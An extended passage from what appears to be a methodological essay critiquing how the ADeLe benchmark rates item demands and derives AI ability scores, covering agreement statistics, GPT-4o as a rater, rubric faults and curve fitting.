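Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters, and it doesn't require every rater to rate every item. It has the same general form:

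alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement instead comes from pooling all the ratings, regardless of who gave them, and drawing pairs at random. There are versions for different kinds of scale. The interval version uses squared differences and assumes equal steps between levels, while the ordinal version uses only the order of the levels and how often raters used each one. In the first example, the pool contains 90 threes and 10 twos, and the interval version gives 1 − 0.20/0.182 = −0.10.

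The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items:

intraclass correlation = (variance between items) / (variance between items + variance from raters and error)

Statisticians estimate these variances from the data, so the intraclass correlation can be slightly negative when items hardly differ. It has several versions, which can give very different results. The "consistency" version ignores a rater's tendency to score high or low, while the "absolute agreement" version counts it as error. For the earlier pair of raters, who scored three items 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, consistency is a perfect 1 but absolute agreement is only 0.67. Absolute agreement is the right version for a demand scale, because an ability of 4.3 means something different if one rater's 4 is another's 3. Separate versions also exist for a single rater and for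 the average of several. The dental study reported 0.84, using a version that treats the three experts as a sample of possible raters.

| Index | When it fits | All items near level 3 | Items at levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_WG | Checking agreement on a single item or anchor | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Two raters, both rating every item | −0.11 | 0.95 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | Any number of raters, with or without gaps | −0.10 | 0.95 |
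| Intraclass correlation | Two or more raters, when the aim is to tell items apart | −0.10 | 0.95 |

All four squared-difference calculations assume that the steps between levels are roughly equal. James and colleagues state this as a condition for using r_WG. If the step from level 4 to level 5+ is much larger than the step from 1 to 2, these indices give a serious disagreement at the top of the scale the same weight as a trivial one at the bottom. The ordinal version of alpha is safer when the spacing is in doubt.

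### The same question for ADeLe

Zhou and colleagues published the consensus level of each item, so we can roughly estimate how well single raters told the items apart. An r_WG of 0.91 implies that ratings of the same item had an average variance of 0.26. On the attention scale, the consensus levels of the 50 items had a variance of about 0.82. Differences between items therefore account for about 0.82/(0.82 + 0.26) = 0.76 of the variation.

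| Dimension | Human r_WG | Consensus levels of the 50 items | Rough single-rater reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | 0.91 | 41 at level 2 or 3 | 0.76 |
| Natural sciences | 0.91 | 26 at level 0, 17 at level 4 | 0.94 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.70 | 25 at level 0, 25 spread over levels 1 to 5+ | 0.76 |

Attention and scan has one of the best r_WG scores of the 18 scales, and social sciences and humanities has the worst, but by this estimate the two scales separate items equally well. Raters disagreed much more on the social science items, but those items also differed much more from one another. For attention, raters who wrote 2 or 3 every time would have been close to the consensus on most items.

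These numbers are approximate because calculating them requires treating the consensus as the true level, which makes reliability look slightly too high, and assuming that no item's r_WG was negative and reset to 0. The estimate for natural sciences also depends on a lopsided sample. Only two of its 50 items ended up at level 1 or 2, so the 0.94 mostly shows that raters can distinguish questions that need no science from questions that need a lot of it. We can't tell whether they would agree on how to distinguish primary-school from middle-school science.

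### Harsh raters and demanding items

An intraclass correlation combines all the error, but researchers need to know where the error comes from to reduce it. If one rater habitually scores a level too high, researchers can retrain that rater or adjust the scores. If raters interpret particular items differently, researchers need more raters or a better rubric.

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed, divides the variation in ratings among its sources. The simplest case has three: differences in how much items demand, differences in how harsh raters are, and everything else, such as one rater finding one item unusually hard. On a demand scale, a harsh rater is one who tends to give higher levels. O'Neill recommends the approach and cites a study of job-performance ratings in which the raters accounted for more of the variation than the people they were rating.

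Once researchers have estimated the sources, they can work out how many raters they need. In an invented example, the variance between items is 1.0, the variance between raters is 0.2 and the remainder is 0.4. If n different raters rate each item and the researchers average their ratings, the errors shrink in proportion:

reliability = 1.0 / (1.0 + (0.2 + 0.4)/n)

| Raters per item | Reliability of the average |
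|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.91 |

Going from one rater to three improves reliability a lot, while going from three to six improves it less and doubles the work. By the same arithmetic, ADeLe's single-rater reliability of 0.76 rises to about 0.90 for the average of three raters, so the final human levels are probably better than the individual ratings. This is only a guide, because ADeLe's raters used votes and discussion instead of averages. Adding raters doesn't remove a mistake that they all share.

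A bigger study could include more sources of variation. For example, if raters rated some items again a month later, researchers could measure how much each person's ratings change over time. This would detect ratings like those that ADeLe's raters couldn't explain afterwards.

Many-facet Rasch models go further and estimate a number for each rater and each item. They belong to the same family as the models PISA uses. A simple version for demand ratings is

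log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = D + H − T_k

where P_k is the chance that a given rater gives a given item level k. D is the item's demand, H is the rater's harshness, and T_k is a threshold for moving from level k − 1 to level k. A harsher rater and a more demanding item both make a higher level more likely, and the model can separate them because each rater rates many items and each item has several raters.

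Suppose Ann and Ben usually rate items about one level higher than the other raters do. They both give item X a 4, while Cara gives it a 3. Cara, Dev and Eve all give item Y a 3. Under ADeLe's rules, neither item needs discussion, so X becomes a 4 and Y becomes a 3. A many-facet model would adjust for Ann and Ben's tendency to rate high and put both items near level 3.

To separate a rater's harshness from the difficulty of the items, the raters need to have some items in common. If Ann and Ben rated one half of the items and Cara, Dev and Eve rated the other half, nobody could tell whether the first half was harder or its raters were harsher. ADeLe had three of its five raters rate each item, so it should have plenty of overlap, as long as the trios varied.

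The model also identifies raters whose ratings it predicts badly, who may be careless or understand the rubric differently. The thresholds show whether each level is ever the most likely rating for an item. If level 2 never is, raters may be unable to tell it from levels 1 and 3, and its description needs work.

Both methods have limits in a study of ADeLe's size. Five raters are too few to show much about how harshness varies among people in general. The simple Rasch model also assumes that each rater is equally harsh about everything. A rater with a law degree might give law questions low levels and chemistry questions high ones, and the model would not account for this unless researchers added a term for it.

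### What ADeLe reports, and what other raters could add

ADeLe reports r_WG for its human raters on each dimension, along with the causes of disagreement. It rightly calculates r_WG before the raters' discussion, which would have raised it. The paper doesn't report weighted kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, an intraclass correlation, a generalizability analysis or a many-facet Rasch model. Anyone with the three original ratings for each item could calculate these in an afternoon.

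Testing the rubric on people who had no part in writing it would need new data. Zhou and colleagues revised the rubrics several times while trying them out on human and AI raters, and then five authors did the final study. They may have shared an understanding that isn't written in the rubrics. Earlier work on job ratings gives some reason for concern, since scales worked less well than their designers hoped when other people borrowed them.

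Outside raters would probably agree less than the authors did, but not on every scale. Native English speakers would misread fewer words. A doctor and a lawyer might agree more closely about items in their own fields than computer scientists do, and agreement on the applied sciences scale could improve a lot. For everyday knowledge, it would be worth recruiting raters from several countries and comparing their average levels, because five people who know each other could easily agree on what "most people" know and still be wrong.

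A second panel could also test whether the consensus levels are reproducible. The r_WG of 0.83 describes agreement between individual ratings, but the levels used later came from the votes and the meeting. If five new raters followed the same procedure with the same 900 items, researchers could compare the two sets of final levels. At the original raters' speed, this would take another 27 to 54 hours of rating, plus the meetings.

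## Using language models as raters

GPT-4o produced all 289,944 of ADeLe's ratings because rating the items by hand would have taken thousands of hours. A benchmark needs to be rated only once, after which researchers can test any number of AI systems against the same levels.

The drawback is that every ability score depends on GPT-4o's ratings, and only 900 of them have a human level to compare with.

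### The rating prompt

Each query covered one item and one scale. The prompt, which Zhou and colleagues published in full, contains the rubric and the item, followed by an instruction to reason step by step and then choose a whole number from 0 to 5. The reply must end with a fixed sentence containing the chosen level, so a program can extract the level.

Researchers can read the model's written reasoning when a rating looks odd. However, Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model's explanations can be after-the-fact rationalisations, and they say the evidence is mixed on whether reasoning improves a model's judgments.

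The DeLeAn prompt also gives the rater no way to decline. A model has to choose a level even if it doesn't understand the question, and its guess looks like any other rating. Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets a model reply that it can't assess a criterion.

### Agreement with the human consensus

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with the human consensus, then did the same for DeepSeek-V3 (a large Chinese model) and Llama-3.1-8B (a small model from Meta). All three models date from 2024. The table shows r_WG for seven of the 18 scales.

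| Scale | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal expression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Natural sciences | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Attention and scan | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Formal sciences | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Applied sciences | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

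(The paper prints Llama's average as 0.74, but the 18 values in the same row average 0.77.)

For two ratings, r_WG depends only on the gap between them:

r_WG = 1 − gap² / (2 × 2.92)

A gap of one level gives an agreement score of 0.83, and a gap of two gives 0.31. If 0.86 is a plain average over items, with no negative values reset to 0, the average squared gap is 0.14 × 2 × 2.92 = 0.82. GPT-4o's root-mean-square distance from the consensus is then about 0.9 levels. For example, it could match the consensus on 21 of 50 items, miss by one level on 25 and miss by two on the other four.

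GPT-4o's 0.86 doesn't show that it rates better than a person, even though the human raters reached 0.83 among themselves. The human figure measures agreement between individuals, while GPT-4o's measures agreement with a consensus, in which individual errors partly cancel out. If the three raters' errors were independent and the consensus were their average, an equally reliable fourth person would score about 0.89 against it.

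In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when a language model and pairs of people graded AI systems' work on financial questions. For final answer quality, the model's agreement with the average human score was 0.72 (weighted kappa), while the people's agreement with each other was 0.57 (Krippendorff's alpha). These are different statistics, but Cao and colleagues also attribute the gap mainly to averaging, which removes some of each person's leniency or strictness.

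On the other hand, the sample may have made GPT-4o look less accurate than it is. It had to include at least three items at each level, presumably according to GPT-4o's own ratings. If a level is rare, many of the items GPT-4o put there will be rated wrongly, so the sample would contain a larger share of mistakes than the full battery.

The attention scale has a bigger problem, because its items are so alike that a rater who wrote "2" every time would score 0.84. GPT-4o barely beats that, and the other two models fall short of it. In natural sciences, where the consensus levels are mostly 0 or 4, the same rater would score only about a third. GPT-4o's 0.94 there is much better evidence that it can distinguish items, at least when their levels are far apart.

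### Where GPT-4o and people disagreed

One multiple-choice item asks about the results of fertilization, with options such as the fusion of haploid sex cells. Human raters put it at level 0 for applied sciences, and GPT-4o put it at level 4. Their rating is easy to defend because the question is about biology, which belongs to the natural sciences scale. GPT-4o may have treated it as a medical question.

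Zhou and colleagues' table shows that GPT-4o rated this item four levels harder than people did. GPT-4o then answered it correctly, which is some evidence that the human level was right. The paper comments that disagreements like this one reflect well on GPT-4o because it rated the item as easier than people did and then answered it correctly, but that contradicts their table.

People rated 22 of the 50 applied-science items at level 0. GPT-4o gave 12 of them the same rating and placed the other ten at levels 1 to 4. Those ten items account for about 63 of the roughly 73 points of squared disagreement on this scale, so most of the disagreement is about whether an item needs any applied science at all.

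DeepSeek-V3 used the same rubric and scored 0.88 on this scale, so the wording can't be the only cause. A simple remedy would be to ask a yes-or-no question first, such as "Does this item require knowledge of medicine, law, education, business or engineering?", and ask for a level only if the answer is yes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls rubrics made up of such questions "atomic", because the rater judges "whether" instead of "how much". There is slight evidence that models answer yes-or-no questions more accurately than graded ones. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on the only yes-or-no criterion, well above its results on the graded criteria.

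GPT-4o also rated some items much too low. Zhou and colleagues write that they found no items that people had put two or more levels above GPT-4o. However, their chart for everyday knowledge shows 13 items at human level 3, which GPT-4o rated as follows:

| GPT-4o's level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Two of these are at least two levels too low. The discrepancy probably arose because the search covered only each item's highest-rated scale. If GPT-4o's ratings determined which scale was highest, the search would rarely have included a scale that GPT-4o had underrated.

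### Shuffling the answer options

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question shouldn't change how much knowledge or reasoning the question requires. To test whether it changed GPT-4o's ratings, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the options in 200 questions and had the model rate them again. The average r_WG between the old and new ratings was 0.92, which they call near-perfect agreement.

By the same calculation, this is a root-mean-square change of about 0.7 of a level. Most scales scored 0.90 or more, but mind modelling scored 0.85 and everyday knowledge only 0.74, a change of about 1.2 levels. On everyday knowledge, GPT-4o agreed more with people (0.83) than with itself, although the two comparisons used different items.

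The shuffling may not be the cause, because language models can give different answers to exactly the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues don't report a second run with the options in their original order. Such a run would be an easy way to separate sensitivity to order from ordinary randomness. If randomness is the main cause, averaging several ratings of each item would help.

Other harmless changes would be worth trying, such as renaming the people in a question or swapping an anchor example for another that should be at the same level. Adding a paragraph of irrelevant text should raise the level for attention but leave the level for knowledge unchanged. Unlike shuffling, this test can catch a rater that gives higher levels to anything long.

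### When the rater also takes the test

GPT-4o rated the items and was also one of the 15 models that took the test. If it tends to rate items as easy when it can answer them, its ratings are partly predictions of its own success. Its results would then fit the scale closely even if the levels were poor predictors of how other systems perform.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's disagreements with people were related to its failures on the same items. The correlation averaged −0.06 over the 18 scales, and they conclude that there is little or no association. But the individual correlations range from −0.35 to 0.38, and the positive and negative values largely cancel out in the average. With 50 items per scale, about one of the 18 should fall beyond ±0.28 by chance, but five do.

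GPT-4o rated ten applied-science items higher than the level 0 that humans gave them, and it answered all ten correctly. Counting these items as successes at levels 1 to 4 would make GPT-4o look better at applied sciences than it is. The rating error would also help any other model that answers the items correctly, so there is no sign of favouritism.

A more direct check is to use a different rater. GPT-4o remained the most predictable of the 15 models when DeepSeek-V3 or Llama-3.1-8B rated the items, so its predictability doesn't come from having rated the items itself.

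*FinTrace* offers a similar check on grading. Cao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 13 models, including itself and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus came first and Sonnet second. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro regraded everything, both lost about 0.02 on an overall scale from 0 to 1, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost only 0.003 and moved ahead of Sonnet. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro also lost about 0.02, so the Claude models' losses aren't clear evidence that Sonnet's grading was biased toward them.

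### Items that are too hard for the rater

Knowing how to solve a problem helps a rater judge how much it demands. One ADeLe item asks whether there is a polynomial in three variables, with integer coefficients, that takes a positive integer n as a value at positive integer inputs exactly when n is not a perfect square. The question is short and uses only school vocabulary, so a rater who can't solve it has to guess its level from how it looks. Human raters and GPT-4o both put it at level 5 for quantitative reasoning, and GPT-4o failed to solve it.

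Llama-3.1-8B's results fit this concern, since its lowest agreement is on formal sciences, which includes mathematics. But it has the highest agreement of the three models on logical reasoning, so general weakness can't be the whole explanation.

The human study has too few of the hardest items to show how well any model rates them. In natural sciences, for example, only two of the 50 items ended up at level 5+. The raters may also have lacked the knowledge to judge the hardest items, as they admitted about some of the specialised ones. Giving both people and models a worked solution would help, although a clear solution can make a hard problem look easy.

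Rao and Callison-Burch found large differences between newer models, and Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than in ADeLe. With the same settings, they had three models grade 80 chatbot conversations on six criteria:

| Grader | Exact matches with the reference labels | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 60.4% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 51.0% | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.4% | 0.00 |

A kappa of zero means agreement was no better than chance. This is a reason to ask for kappa as well as r_WG before relying on a small model. It doesn't prove that Llama's ADeLe ratings are worthless, because the task was different and a language model wrote the reference labels.

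The choice of model mattered more than any other factor tested. Taking a majority vote over several gradings by the same model raised Gemini's exact-match rate by at most about one percentage point and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's. A panel of all three models did worse than Gemini alone. Each setup ran only once, so the small differences could be noise, but there is no sign that voting can make up for a weak grader.

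Practice examples also seem to help models less than they helped the human raters in the military studies. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini-3-Flash five graded examples before it marked students' chemistry answers, and its agreement with the human marks rose only from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of the 819 decisions, 54 changed to agree with the human marks and 32 changed to disagree.

### Errors that agreement can't reveal

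Another ADeLe item describes gossip about a celebrity. If she says nothing, people will believe it, and if she denies it, it will spread further. The solver has to choose the statement that must be true, and one of the options is that she can't stop the gossip from damaging her reputation.

People and GPT-4o both rated this item level 5 for mind modelling. Under the one-in-ten rule, only about one person in 10,000 should be able to solve it, which is hard to believe. GPT-4o answered it correctly. Zhou and colleagues call such cases strange and acknowledge that both raters may be wrong, but the ratings still count as perfect agreement, with an r_WG of 1.

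People and language models could easily make the same mistakes, because models learn from text that people wrote and both use the same rubric. Raters who apply a faulty rubric correctly will reproduce its faults. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) introduces RIFT, a classification of rubric faults that separates those that make ratings inconsistent from those that make consistent ratings misleading. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies RIFT to medical benchmarks and defines seven faults. These faults concern rubrics for grading answers, but most have a counterpart in demand scales. The last column of the table is a rough judgment of whether comparing raters would expose each fault.

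| Fault | Meaning | Would raters disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Evaluative words without an objective anchor | Usually |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one criterion | Often |
| Ungrounded | A factual check without the facts needed to make it | Often |
| Missing criteria | No criterion for something the task requires | No |
| Redundant | Two criteria that count the same thing | No |
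| Low signal | Similar scores for answers of very different quality | No |
| Hackable | High scores for answers that are not really better | No |

Consistent scoring doesn't rule out these faults either. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write rubrics for the notes that an AI system produced from 823 patient encounters. When a language model graded the same note twice with a clinician's rubric, the median difference between its scores was 0 points out of 100. A model that misapplied the rubric in the same way each time could be just as consistent.

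Shah and colleagues checked the model grader against clinicians, who each picked the best and worst of several notes. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the model scored the best note higher than the worst in every combination of three runs, and 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed. The accepted rubrics separate good notes from bad ones very well, partly because the researchers had removed those that didn't.

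The agreement between "LLM" and clinician in the paper's title refers to how similarly notes rank under rubrics written by clinicians and rubrics written by a model. A language model did the scoring in both cases, so the comparison can't show whether clinicians would give the same scores. Canvas Medical, which makes the system, paid for the work.

The best protection against shared errors is evidence from outside the rating process. For example, researchers could simply give the gossip question to 100 people. If 60 get it right, it isn't a level 5 item, even if every rater placed it there.

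### Replacing the rater

Companies update and retire their models, so anyone adding items to a scale will eventually have to use a different rater. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the results for DeepSeek-V3 that their method doesn't depend on a particular model. But r_WG doesn't show the direction of a disagreement. Two models could both score 0.85 against people even if one rates slightly too high and the other slightly too low.

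*FinTrace* shows that changing the grader can shift a model's scores while barely affecting the ranking. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 and graded the same answers with the same rubrics, the two rankings of the 13 models had a correlation of 0.989, and only two pairs of neighbours swapped places. (A program calculates three of the nine measures, so those couldn't change.) But Claude Opus 4.6's score for factual correctness fell from 2.65 to 1.93 out of 5, and its score for making steady progress rose from 3.49 to 4.11.

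Cao and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare models graded by the same grader. That is enough for a leaderboard, but the levels of a demand scale must mean the same thing from one rater to the next. If a new rater puts every item half a level higher, every system's measured ability will rise by about half a level, even though no system has improved.

Researchers could use the 900 human ratings to detect such shifts. They could have a new model rate these items first, then calculate its average signed difference from the consensus on each scale. With 50 items per scale and typical gaps of 0.9 of a level, the standard error is about 0.9/√50 = 0.13, so a shift of a quarter of a level would be just about detectable. A shift confined to the top level would be harder to detect because few of the 50 items are at that level.

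A larger set of reference items would help, especially if it covered every level evenly. In a study by Shah and colleagues, the median score rose from about 84% to 95% as the notes improved, while the rank correlation between two clinicians' rubrics fell from 0.47–0.57 to 0.38–0.43. They attribute the fall to the notes having become harder to tell apart. Researchers who compare an old rater on varied items with a new one on similar items could therefore mistake such a fall for a fault in the new rater.

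## Turning rated items into an ability score

Once the items have levels, researchers can calculate a system's abilities from its own right and wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues run the system on every item. Then, for each of the 18 dimensions, they select the items that mainly test that dimension, plot the success rate at each level, and fit a falling curve to the points. The system's ability on that dimension is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

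### Choosing the items

A system that fails a question about kidney disease may lack medical knowledge or may have misread the question. Items that demand only one ability would measure it most cleanly, but ADeLe has very few of them. Nearly every written question, for example, demands some comprehension.

Zhou and colleagues settle for a weaker rule, called "dominant" slicing, in which an item counts towards a dimension only if it has no higher level on any other. They illustrate it with three questions, all at level 2 for identifying relevant information. A question about population counts because 2 is its highest level on any dimension. A question about a Baron Todd is excluded because it has a 3 on another dimension. A question about a 58-year-old man is also excluded because it is at level 5 for applied sciences, so a system that fails it likely does so for lack of medical knowledge.

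An item counts towards an ability if none of its other demands is higher, so ties are allowed. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence writes on the project website that the other demands must be "lower", but the paper's supplement allows them to be equal, as do Romero and colleagues when they reuse the rule. The item counts printed on the paper's curves confirm that ties are included, because they add up to about 50,000 over the 18 dimensions, while the battery has only 16,108 items. The average item therefore counts towards about three abilities, and one failure can lower several scores at once.

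The rule also leaves some levels nearly empty:

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied sciences | 4 | 229 | 1,260 | 4,140 | 1,390 |
| Natural sciences | 0 | 57 | 663 | 2,366 | 699 |
| Attention and scan | 16 | 317 | 1,322 | 322 | 19 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | 0 | 8 | 59 | 321 | 230 |
| Mind modelling | 0 | 53 | 138 | 139 | 13 |

No dimension has any items at level 0, because such an item would need to be at level 0 on every dimension. Mind modelling has only 13 items at level 5, too few to estimate a system's success rate precisely. If a system gets about half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 27 percentage points either way.

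### Fitting the curve

The result for each dimension is up to five points, one per level. Zhou and colleagues fit a logistic curve through them. With a for the 50% level, d for the demand level and k for the steepness, as before, it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

If the curve is steep, an item's level is nearly enough to predict whether the system will get it right. The curves for attention and for calibrating knowns and unknowns are steep. The curves for social sciences and humanities are much flatter, so a history question's level is less useful for predicting which systems can answer it.

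Zhou and colleagues give each level the same total weight. Otherwise, the 4,140 applied-science items at level 4 would far outweigh the 229 at level 2. If a level has fewer than 100 items, its weight shrinks in proportion, so the 13 hardest mind-modelling items have little influence on the curve. That is sensible given how few they are, but it also makes the mind-modelling score weak evidence of ability on hard problems.

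They also add an artificial data point that sets the success rate to zero at level 20, and give it as much weight as all the real levels combined. This matters a great deal for stronger systems, but hardly at all for a system with an ability of 4 and a steepness of 1.2, because its curve is already down to about five in a billion at that level.

The published scores are actually the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which is usually close to the 50% level. In terms of the equation above, it is

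area = ln(1 + e^(ka)) / k

With a = 4 and k = 1.2, the area is 4.01. Zhou and colleagues prefer the area because it can't be negative. A very weak system may succeed less than half the time even on the easiest items, which puts its 50% level below zero. If a is −1 and k is 1, for example, the area is 0.3. The two measures also differ when the curve is flat. With a = 4 and k = 0.4, the area is 4.5, half a level above the 50% level.

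### One ability, two test scores

Suppose the system with an ability of 4 and a steepness of 1.2 takes two tests of 100 items each. Test A is mostly easy and test B is mostly hard.

| Level | Chance of success | Items in A | Expected right | Items in B | Expected right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 30 | 29.2 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 92% | 30 | 27.5 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 77% | 20 | 15.4 | 10 | 7.7 |
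| 4 | 50% | 10 | 5.0 | 30 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 23% | 10 | 2.3 | 50 | 11.6 |
| All | | 100 | 79 | 100 | 44 |

The system scores 79% on A and 44% on B. Its chance of success at each level is the same in both tests, so both give the same curve and an ability of 4. Someone who saw only the percentages would think that two different systems had taken the tests, or that one system had got much worse.

With real tests this short, the two estimates would differ somewhat by chance. Test A has only ten items at level 4, and the system could easily get three or seven right. ADeLe is large enough to avoid this problem on most dimensions. For example, Llama-3.1-405B's ability of 4.3 in natural sciences comes from 3,785 items. None are at level 1 and only 57 are at level 2, but 3,065 are at levels 4 and 5, on either side of the point where the curve passes 50%.

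Zhou and colleagues also made a shorter battery, ADeLe-Light, by finding clusters of items with almost the same levels and randomly removing 90% of the items in them. The 15 models' profiles barely changed when only the remaining 6,179 items were used. This is encouraging, but it is a mild test of the claim that ability doesn't depend on the test, because the shorter battery is a subset of the longer one and has a similar mix of levels. A stronger test would compare abilities estimated from two sets of benchmarks with no items in common.

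### Scores above 5

ADeLe has no items above level 5, yet some systems have ability scores well above 5. A score of 7 means that the system's success curve, if extended past the last data point, would fall to 50% at level 7. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the battery has too few extremely hard items and that the best models still succeed fairly often at level 5.

The made-up point at level 20 then starts to matter. The table below shows three invented systems, with success rates at levels 3, 4 and 5 only. Each system's ability is the level at which its fitted success rate is 50%. The fit uses least squares with equal weight on the three levels, first without the point at level 20 and then with it.

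| Success at levels 3, 4 and 5 | Ability without the fixed point | Ability with it |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 85%, 80% | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| 90%, 87%, 84% | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| 95%, 95%, 95% | None | About 10 |

The first two systems differ by at most four percentage points at any level. Without the fixed point, their abilities are almost three levels apart, because a small change in a nearly flat line greatly shifts where it crosses 50%. The fixed point reduces the gap to 0.7, so it does prevent some absurd results.

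The third system shows no sign of getting worse as the items get harder, so its results don't show where it would start to fail. It still gets an ability of about 10, which comes almost entirely from the assumption about level 20. If we moved the fixed point from level 20 to level 15, the same answers would give an ability of about 8.4.

Zhou and colleagues defend the assumption of zero success at level 20 as plausible given what the levels mean. Under the one-in-ten rule, only one person in 10¹⁹ could solve a level 20 item, so no human ever would. But that doesn't settle whether a machine could, and zero at level 12 or level 30 would be about as easy to defend. Scores above 5 are probably good enough to show that one system is stronger than another, but I would not trust the size of the difference.

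The open top level can instead make a system's ability look too low. An item rated "5+" may belong at level 7, but the calculation plots it at 5. If the system fails many such items, its success rate at level 5 looks lower than it should.

The ceiling is now a practical problem. Researchers who extended the scoring to 21 models found that at least one model scored above 5 in every group of dimensions, and much stronger models have come out since. The solution is to write and rate items at levels 6, 7 and 8. Zhou and colleagues point out that this would barely change the scores of older systems, which would fail nearly all of the new items. The scores of the strongest systems could change a lot, because real results would replace the assumption.

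The fixed point can also hide a bad fit. Since the fitted curve has to reach zero by level 20, it slopes downwards even if the data don't, and the system still gets a normal-looking ability score. Among the items where a dimension is dominant, success should fall as the level rises, and it does for 17 of the 18 dimensions. The exception is spatio-physical reasoning, where Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the small number of items at levels 1 and 2.

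### Item response theory

Item response theory, which PISA uses, has the same kind of curve but estimates the difficulties from test-takers' answers. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best explain all the right and wrong answers. Some versions also give each item its own curve steepness, or add a minimum success rate to allow for guessing.

Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters in these models, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The program needs a convention to fix the numbers, such as setting the average ability to 0. Suppose three AI systems have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and a much stronger system is added at 4. The average is now 1, so the program subtracts 1 from every value, and the original three drop to −2, −1 and 0 even though they haven't changed.

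This kind of shift is easy to undo by holding the difficulty of some items fixed. A change in the relative difficulty of items is a bigger problem. Suppose older models fail at long multiplication, and newer ones can do it because they write out the steps. The program has to assign each multiplication item a single difficulty, which will fall between the values that fit each group. That can alter the older models' scores relative to each other, and no simple correction will restore them.

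In *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* (2026), the ADeLe Team directs this criticism mainly at the Epoch Capability Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates by applying item response theory to many models and benchmarks. The team objects that the index's scale depends on which models and benchmarks are included. It makes a similar argument against factor analysis, which identifies abilities from the pattern of differences between systems. If every model in the sample has an ability, or none does, the ability causes no differences and the analysis can't find it. These criticisms are right in principle, but the team doesn't measure how far the index has moved in practice, and it is promoting a rival method.

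Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model is closer to ADeLe. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the model builds an item's difficulty from its features:

difficulty = constant + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

For example, a study of addition might find that each digit adds 0.3 to the difficulty and each carry adds 0.7. With the constant set to zero, a three-digit sum with two carries has a difficulty of 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.3. Researchers can calculate this before anyone has tried the sum, whereas ordinary item response theory needs answers to each new item to estimate its difficulty.

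Like ADeLe, Fischer's model starts from a table that lists what each item demands. But it combines the demands into one difficulty and gives each test-taker one ability score, so it can't produce a profile of separate abilities. It also estimates how much each demand adds to difficulty from a group of test-takers, and a different group could give different weights.

### What independence costs

A model's ADeLe score doesn't depend on other systems' results, so a company can score an unreleased model in private, and the score doesn't change when new models appear. Zhou and colleagues note that psychologists rarely estimate a person's ability from that person's answers alone, because collecting enough answers is expensive, which is much less of a problem with a language model.

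The drawback is that ADeLe never uses test results to correct the ratings. For example, GPT-4o and the human raters both put the earlier question about the celebrity and the gossip at level 5 for mind modelling, although it looks much easier. If weak models kept getting it right, item response theory would lower its difficulty. In ADeLe it stays at level 5, where it is one of only 13 items, so a system that gets it right gains almost eight percentage points at that level.

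Item response theory can also detect a question with a wrong answer key, because strong models would fail it as often as weak ones. A method that looks at one system at a time can't distinguish this error from an ordinary failure.

As a compromise, researchers could take the levels from the rubric, test a varied group of models, and send any item with surprising results back to the raters. The researchers would leave that item out of the scores until someone found a reason for the surprise, such as a misreading of the rubric. The models' results would influence which items people check, but the rubric would still set the scale.

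### When the score measures something else

The ability score also depends more on the test than the worked example suggests. In that example, every item at a given level was equally hard for the system. Real items at the same level differ in their other demands, and the dominant rule only partly deals with this.

Suppose an item asks how much an insurance policy will pay after a flood. The policy is long and convoluted, so the item is at level 4 for verbal comprehension, and the calculation is at level 3 for quantitative reasoning. A system at level 5 in comprehension and level 1 in quantitative reasoning will understand the policy but get the calculation wrong. The failure counts only against comprehension, because that is the item's highest demand.

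If such items are common, the error is large. Suppose the system gets 80% of the level 4 comprehension items right when they involve no arithmetic and 10% when they do. If half of the items involve arithmetic, its success rate at level 4 is 45%, and its comprehension appears to be below level 4 instead of around 5. The error pulls strong abilities down towards weak ones, so real profiles may be more uneven than they look. This matters most for systems with one serious weakness, which are the systems a profile should identify.

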